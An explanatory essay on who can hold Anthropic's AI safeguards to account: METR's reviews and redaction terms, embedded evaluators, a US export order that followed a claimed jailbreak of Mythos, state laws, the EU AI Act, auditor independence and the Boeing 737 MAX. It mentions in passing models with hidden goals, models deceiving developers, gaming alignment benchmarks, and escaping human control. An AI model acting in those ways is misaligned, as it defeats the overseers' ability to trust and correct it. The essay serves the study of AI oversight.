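Anthropic found the January incident because it was preparing for an outside review, and might have missed it otherwise. In July it had searched about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three incidents. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, staff came across a set that the first search had missed, and it contained the fourth. They then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude read the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and staff found nothing else of similar or worse severity.

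### Veto, redaction and eleven weeks on site

METR began reviewing the February Risk Report on 6 March. It sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered the review on 27 April. In it, METR called the evidence on automated research inadequate. Because the two organisations had a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic could check the text for sensitive information and remove any it found. Anthropic could also veto publication.

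Anthropic used neither power, and METR said it wanted later agreements to allow only redactions. Even an unused veto can do damage, because readers cannot tell whether the reviewers softened their wording to avoid it. METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so people would have asked why if the review had never appeared.

The veto remained in place for the next review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the August report's argument that Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. The review, from October, was "relatively lightweight" and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes to wording and method after feedback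 from the company but changed none of its conclusions.

Reviewers who have only the company's report can test whether its conclusions follow from its evidence and see what Anthropic cut from the public version. They are unlikely to notice anything Anthropic left out of both versions. thezvi's fairly favourable view of the August report depended on the assumption that the company was not "silently omitting the worst of it", which this kind of review cannot confirm.

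METR had much better access for its study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, which is roughly half a year's work for one person. They interviewed employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units in which developers sell the use of their models, and METR used them mostly for data analysis. Lorica notes that METR still did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

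Publishing the results was harder because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

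Anthropic's reason for withholding the evidence is believable. The study was about how to do AI research faster, so publishing the best evidence might have helped rivals do the same, which would also have been a risk. But METR reported that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. The public could not see that evidence and had to rely on METR's interpretation. That is better than relying on Anthropic's alone, provided METR is independent.

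| METR's review | What METR worked from | Time since Anthropic's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Drafts with and without redactions, and other material | None |
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report, March 2026 | Unredacted report, draft internal review, answers to questions | About a month |
| Automated research in the February report, May 2026 | The report, an internal review, survey questions, some monitoring results | More than two months |
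| Misalignment in the August report, October 2026 | The internal Risk Report only | 67 days |
| Automated research in the August report, November 2026 | The private Risk Report and extensive data from the on-site study | 83 days |

Only the pilot review came out at the same time as Anthropic's report, and no decision depended on the pilot. In the other cases, Anthropic's models were already in use. The May review did not apply to Mythos Preview, the more capable model that Anthropic had begun offering to selected companies in April.

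The effect on Anthropic's later texts was modest. METR expected the company to revise the public sabotage report for Opus 4.6 along the lines of a draft it received on 3 March, and to correct one sentence in the February Risk Report. For each document, METR wrote one review of the original and another of the expected revision. It recommended the review of the original, which let readers see how good the argument had been before an outsider criticised it.

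### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The team is to check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its models and how it trains them. Evaluators inside the company might also notice what it leaves out of its own disclosures, since Amodei conceded that Anthropic chooses "what to include and omit" in them.

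Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun receiving this access. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and Accenture and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, workspace, and access to internal tools similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

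Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes under this arrangement. It can require redactions, but only in categories it defined beforehand. These include customer data, confidential legal advice and the design of models, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article on the announcement. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal what was redacted.

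Giving up the veto is an improvement that METR had wanted since the spring. However, Anthropic never vetoed any of the reviews it had that power over, whereas its redactions removed most of the best evidence from the November study. The new categories may or may not let METR publish more next time. Anthropic decides what falls within them, so it would decide whether a finding about faster research reveals too much about the design of its models.

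Both Amodei and the company compare embedded evaluators to the government examiners who work inside large banks. The blogger SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison and answers the title's question with "No." Gyges has several objections:

- METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands of people.
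- METR itself acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.
- METR refuses cash from AI developers but accepts tokens worth a great deal of money. Some of its recent funding came through a RAND programme financed by Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders, according to Gyges, have invested in Anthropic.
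- Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes.

The small staff is perhaps the least serious of these problems. Six people cannot watch everything at Anthropic, but they can choose what to examine, and an employee who may have to answer their questions has a reason to keep proper records. The concerns about independence are fair, and Anthropic's own conflict rules would miss most of them because they do not cover friendships or donors' investments. But METR has publicly called one of Anthropic's arguments inadequate and criticised another report for understating how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, which a reviewer trying to please the company probably would not have done.

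The last objection is the hardest to answer. Gyges was writing a month before Anthropic announced the terms, but they don't oblige the company to keep METR on after a hostile report. Expelling METR would be embarrassing, since Amodei has made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan for the whole industry. Still, reviewers who need an invitation have some reason to avoid some disputes with the company. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. Public funding and a legal right of access would partly answer Gyges's objection.

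### When a reviewer finds the case inadequate

Suppose an outside reviewer concludes that the evidence in the next Risk Report does not support the report's rating, and publishes a review that says so and recommends improvements. Version 3.4 then requires nothing more of Anthropic, which does not have to reply, revise the report, raise the rating or hold back a model. The chief executive and the RSO do not have to decide again, and the Board and the LTBT gain no new vote.

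METR's verdict on the February report is the nearest real example. METR calls a problem "critical", its most serious grade, if the problem is severe enough to make it disagree with the report's conclusion. It found several "significant" problems but no critical ones. METR said that without evidence from outside the report, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have called some of the problems critical if the answers had not satisfied it. Opus 4.6 stayed on sale, which was reasonable because METR agreed that the risk was very low.

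So this case does not show what Anthropic would do if a reviewer rejected the conclusion itself. Under the policy, neither a significant grade nor a critical one has any formal effect. METR came closer to that kind of disagreement in November, when it judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the research threshold by July. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. METR's work may have influenced that statement, but Anthropic had already warned investors on 2 November that it might be about to meet the threshold.

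A review could matter even without formal power. Anthropic writes that it wants reviewers' conclusions to "carry significant weight" with the public and its own employees. Hundreds of those employees can compare a critical review with the unredacted report. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of an employer, to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. If Karnofsky is right that much of the old policy's effect came from fear of embarrassment, a public verdict of "inadequate" could push the company to do better.

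There is some sign of this. In April METR recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would reveal a speed-up in research earlier than a staff survey could, and in August the company cited leading indicators of this kind. But Anthropic was already monitoring the pace of improvement in February, so METR's recommendation doesn't fully explain the change. Publicity also works slowly, and it has the least effect when the public cannot see the disputed evidence. A critical review published two months after a launch may improve the next Risk Report, but it comes too late to delay the model.

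Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, again giving personal views and not METR's, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" puts "the cart before the horse", because AI companies do not yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to game it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, raised more practical problems, EconoTimes reports. Reviewers who use different methods produce results that are hard to compare, and repeating a test may require access to a model's weights. Testing a model alone can also miss what it can do with the right software around it.

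An embedded evaluator can therefore verify that Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model for research, but has no comparable way to verify that the model's risk is "low". Giving METR the power to block a release would not change this. Its evaluators would have to judge what is adequate with the same unsettled methods as the two executives, but blocking a release would not put their own company's revenue at risk.

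## Auditors and regulators who could overrule the company

The US government is the only outside body known to have forced Claude models off the market. It did so for less than three weeks in June 2026, using export controls unrelated to Anthropic's scaling policy. Officials and auditors can also examine the company's safeguards under state laws, a European regulation and a White House accord. Their powers to deal with a weak safeguard range from writing a report to ordering a recall.

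### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei ordering Anthropic to suspend exports of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 and to stop foreign nationals from using them. A US official confirmed the letter. The administration feared that Chinese or Russian intelligence services could use the models for cyberattacks, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the ban covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States", and that Anthropic turned both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* was right that a shutdown took place, although the government's order was narrower.

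The Commerce Department acted after another company claimed it could jailbreak Mythos, according to an Axios report relayed in Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*. If so, officials had in effect judged Anthropic's safeguards inadequate. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding and argued, in a statement quoted by LBC (2026), that the same standard, applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an interest in arguing this, but the point has some force. In its own case for ASL-3, Anthropic assumed that an effective public jailbreak might be available on one day in every five to ten, and probably no developer could meet a standard that allows no jailbreaks.

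Outsiders can't tell whether that was the standard, because the government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the ban had also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so it restricted staff more than Anthropic's April restriction of Mythos Preview, which left them free to use the model. Press accounts mention no limit on training.

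The episode shows that an outside authority can stop a model within hours. It is a poor template for regular oversight, and Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported that both supporters and opponents of AI regulation criticized the order. Newsday (2026) reported that ten days before the order, President Trump had set up a scheme in which developers could volunteer their models for up to a month of government vetting before release. A lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* asked why any developer would volunteer if inaccurate tests could lead to a shutdown. The vetting rules were also confidential, and in September advocacy groups used ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) to ask the president to publish them.

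### State laws that enforce the company's own plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to turning a voluntary scaling policy into a legal duty. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies most heavily to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they review the "adequacy of mitigations" before they deploy a model or use it extensively in-house. The state can punish a developer that breaks its framework, but it can't punish one for having a weak framework because the law sets no required level of protection.

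Anthropic also chose which plan the law would bind it to. In December 2025, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept the RSP as a voluntary policy. Under SB 53, a developer can amend its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

Only the Attorney General can sue for a breach of SB 53, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes. The law provides for injunctions only to protect whistleblowers, so a court could not use it to stop a model because of weak safeguards.

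The missing classifiers on the contractor platforms would probably have fallen outside this law. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but the definition covers deaths or injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from an actual catastrophe, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Eleven months without classifiers and without known harm fits none of these. The ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk looks like a more promising basis for a case, since Anthropic published a "very low" rating in February and later raised it. However, the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The Attorney General would have to argue that it was unreasonable to publish the rating without checking that the classifiers were on.

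SB 53 may be more useful for getting evidence out of the company. It protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General about a specific and substantial danger or a breach of the law. Someone who drafts Risk Reports could therefore take a serious concern to the state, whereas Anthropic's own reporting channel leads to its executives and Board.

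In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If the state wins, a court will have ruled on whether a developer's safeguards were adequate, though only after the incidents. Attorney General Rob Bonta told an audience in September that his team was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic, according to Cheng's *Rob Bonta* (2026).

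New York's RAISE Act takes effect in its amended form on 1 January 2027 and largely copies California's law. The law firm DWT's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) sets out the differences. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will monitor compliance and can write further rules. Large developers must file a statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement covers names, addresses, owners and contacts, and the office does not have to approve anyone's safeguards.

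An earlier version of the RAISE Act would have banned a release if the developer itself judged the danger of critical harm to be unreasonable, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. Even that ban would have depended on the company's own judgment. Legislators in New York and California also dropped compulsory third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Illinois has since become the third state with a frontier AI law, and its law also covers transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

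### What the European Commission can order

The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the power that California and New York lack. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, protect them against theft, reduce "systemic risks" and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, ask for access to the source code, and test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A panel of outside scientists can alert the Commission to a danger.

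If the Commission finds a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the provider to reduce the risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. A provider that disobeys can face a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's maximum penalty for one violation.

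Anthropic has also signed the EU's code of practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that providers can use to show compliance with the Act. Signatories decide in advance what level of systemic risk they will accept. They promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable, and otherwise to withhold, restrict or withdraw it until they are. This promise is the closest thing Anthropic still has to its old rule, because version 3.4 of the RSP doesn't state what happens if the company finds a risk unjustified. Anthropic still sets the criteria and first judges whether a model meets them, but in this case a regulator can disagree and act.

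The Commission's authority is less certain before a model goes on the market. The Act largely exempts research, testing and development before that point, while the code covers the model's whole life. A danger that arises while Anthropic's staff use an unreleased model for research may therefore be harder for the Commission to stop than a danger to European customers.

### Auditors by 31 December

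Amodei and representatives of five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of protection. Companies are to have internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and an independent board committee to make sure problems are fixed. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves.

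At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditor is thus due a month before the standards, which the companies write themselves. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

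An auditor who checks whether controls are operating could still be valuable, since that check would have exposed the missing classifiers in 2025. But the company hires the auditor, and an adverse report goes to a committee of the company's own board.

| Outside authority | Can it find a safeguard inadequate, and on what evidence? | Must anything stop if it does? |
|---|---|---|
| California's Attorney General, under SB 53 | Only as a breach of the developer's own framework or a misleading statement, from published reports, confidential filings and whistleblowers | No. A court can impose a fine |
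| New York's AI office, from January 2027 | The Act sets no standard of adequacy, though the office can write rules. It will have filings, incident reports and quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | No. The state can impose fines |
| European Commission | Yes, from documents, incident reports and its own tests | Yes, if it orders a restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Yes, from whatever access the company gives | No. The board committee is to see that the company fixes the problem |
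| US Commerce Department, using export controls | It apparently did in June 2026, after another company claimed a jailbreak | Yes, for foreign users, and in practice for everyone |

### Proposals for a binding verdict

One group of proposals would make audits more trustworthy without changing who decides. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest is a time-limited audit that depends heavily on what the company provides, and the highest is continuous checking that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. METR's review of the misalignment section in August's Risk Report, which relied on the company's own text, would rank near the bottom. Grading would stop a developer from presenting a light review as a thorough one, but no one would have to act on a bad result unless a law or contract made release depend on passing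 at a given level.

Someone else could also set the criteria before the results are in. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023), co-written by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, proposes that a government set the outcomes it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to work out detailed requirements. Developers would have to buy oversight from one of these regulators. For ASL-3, the regulator might have set a pass mark for the classifiers before testing began, and Anthropic would not have been free to interpret an unclear result. Preset tests go out of date, however, which is partly why Anthropic dropped them. Developers would also choose among competing regulators, so the scheme would need a way to stop regulators from being lenient to win business.

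*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues, 2023) discusses requiring a licence to deploy the most capable models. Anthropic would then have to persuade the licensing body before releasing such a model, whereas without licensing it could release the model unless an official intervened. The old RSP also required permission to proceed, but Anthropic's two executives gave it. A licence requirement for deployment alone would leave the company free to train a model and use it internally, so a law aimed at automated research would have to cover training and internal use too.

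In his November essay, Amodei outlined federal legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also pace progress at the frontier and set a speed limit to prevent full "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance. A speed limit set as a fixed wait would be the easiest of these to enforce. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presents Anthropic's 14-day wait as a small first step towards such a limit. A wait required by law would begin without anyone having to prove that a safeguard was weak, but it would also end on schedule, whether or not the safeguards were good enough by then.

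Mandatory audits or embedded evaluators would take the decision away from Anthropic only if an auditor's or regulator's refusal had legal force. Even without that force, they would make it harder for the company to choose its reviewers or dismiss them. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on 8 December that California lawmakers want to station independent auditors inside AI companies.

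In passages Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also argues that a company that obeys AI legislation should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care, and that states should mostly be free to go further than a federal law. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but thinks liability is not enough by itself. Courts usually rule on safeguards only after they have failed.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

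The best evidence on how an auditor's independence affects the results comes from industrial pollution audits in Gujarat, India. Some plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment, run with the regulator, that randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a different system.

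For the selected plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but repeat measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings clustered just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction coming from the heaviest polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

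This is strong evidence against the accord's arrangement, in which each company hires its own auditor. The researchers introduced several changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. New York has one element of the better design, because large developers will share the running costs of its AI office and none can stop paying a particular examiner. But the office will collect reports and has no duty to audit safeguards.

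The comparison with AI is good for simple facts but poor for hard judgments. A second technician can measure a chimney again, and a second auditor could check whether a classifier is running on every platform. No instrument measures whether a model has hidden goals, and two honest experts might disagree about the same evidence. Gujarat also had a numerical emissions limit, hundreds of plants and many audit firms. The accord has six companies and there are very few qualified evaluators, so assigning auditors at random would mean little. Gujarat's plants knew the regulator could close them for serious violations, so they had a reason to cut emissions once auditors reported honestly. A truthful auditor of Anthropic would have that kind of backing in Europe but not, for now, under California's or New York's law.

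### When the regulator hands the judgment back

Boeing's 737 MAX shows that a regulator's approval does not guarantee safety. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before it can carry passengers in the United States, certified the MAX in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading led flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

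The FAA lacked the staff to check everything itself, so it authorised Boeing employees to make many of the findings on its behalf. They legally acted for the FAA but otherwise still worked for Boeing. The *Joint Authorities Technical Review* (2019), by a panel of aviation authorities from several countries, concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS and was too little involved to judge independently whether Boeing's work on it was adequate. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, raising the largest single movement of the tail from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA staff did not fully understand the change.

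*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports the findings of an 18-month investigation by House of Representatives committee staff. They found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the fault in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew this but did not tell the agency. Among such employees who responded to a 2016 company survey, 39 per cent said they had perceived undue pressure. The investigators also found cases in which FAA managers overruled their own engineers and sided with Boeing.

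An independent regulator did not guarantee a timely halt either. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded them only after the second crash, when many other countries had already done so. The grounding lasted 20 months.

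AI regulators would face a similar gap in expertise. Anthropic's staff understand its models better than any official does, so a licensing body would be tempted to rely on their tests and then on their conclusions. Two people inside the company might then still decide whether its safeguards are adequate, but with a government's authority behind them. The EU's code carries some of this risk because signatories write their own acceptance criteria.

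Boeing kept important facts from its regulator, while Anthropic published the contractor gap and its doubts about its own ratings. But the FAA had decades of accident data and detailed standards for how unlikely a catastrophic failure must be, whereas an AI regulator would be delegating judgments that nobody yet knows how to standardise. A regulator also can't recall stolen model weights the way it can ground every aircraft of a type.

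### Expertise, secrecy, delay and rivals

METR is small, and even its largest study of Anthropic left much open to interpretation. The EU's code allows for a shortage of evaluators by letting signatories skip the independent testing it otherwise requires for their most capable models if they search properly and find nobody qualified. A law that required an auditor's approval would either need a similar exemption, which would weaken it, or cause long queues. Public funding would ease the shortage over several years, though regulators would have to compete with the AI companies for the same people.

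Secrecy makes any regulator harder to judge. Under SB 53, incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised totals. The secrecy is reasonable because a detailed report on a weak safeguard could help an attacker. But if officials wrongly accept Anthropic's account, the public may not find out. If a regulator had to publish its standard, its verdict and the date, it would reveal much less than a full report would, and outsiders could still criticise its decisions.

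Companies can also shape the rules before any audit takes place. California lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). New York cut the maximum fines in its RAISE Act from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Karpf objects to letting Amodei lead on regulation when his company is winning the race he wants to slow (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026). Amodei's conflict of interest is a reason to have others write the details, but a weak reason to reject his proposals, several of which would restrict Anthropic.

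A delay wastes time only if the safeguards are already good enough, which nobody knows for certain at the start. A fixed review period of a month or two would limit the time lost, provided the model stayed off the market if the reviewer rejected it. If the model could go on sale automatically when the period ended, a company would benefit from answering the reviewer's questions slowly.

Anthropic defends its looser policy by arguing that a lone pause achieves little while rivals carry on. This is the hardest objection, and a binding rule partly answers it by stopping the rivals too. A two-month review sets a company back less if its competitors must also wait. But the accord covers six companies, and state and European rules depend on a developer's connection to those markets. A foreign developer could train a dangerous model without offering it there, and once it published the weights, no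 regulator could withdraw them. The state laws also may not last, since DWT warns that the Trump administration could challenge them as obstacles to a national standard.
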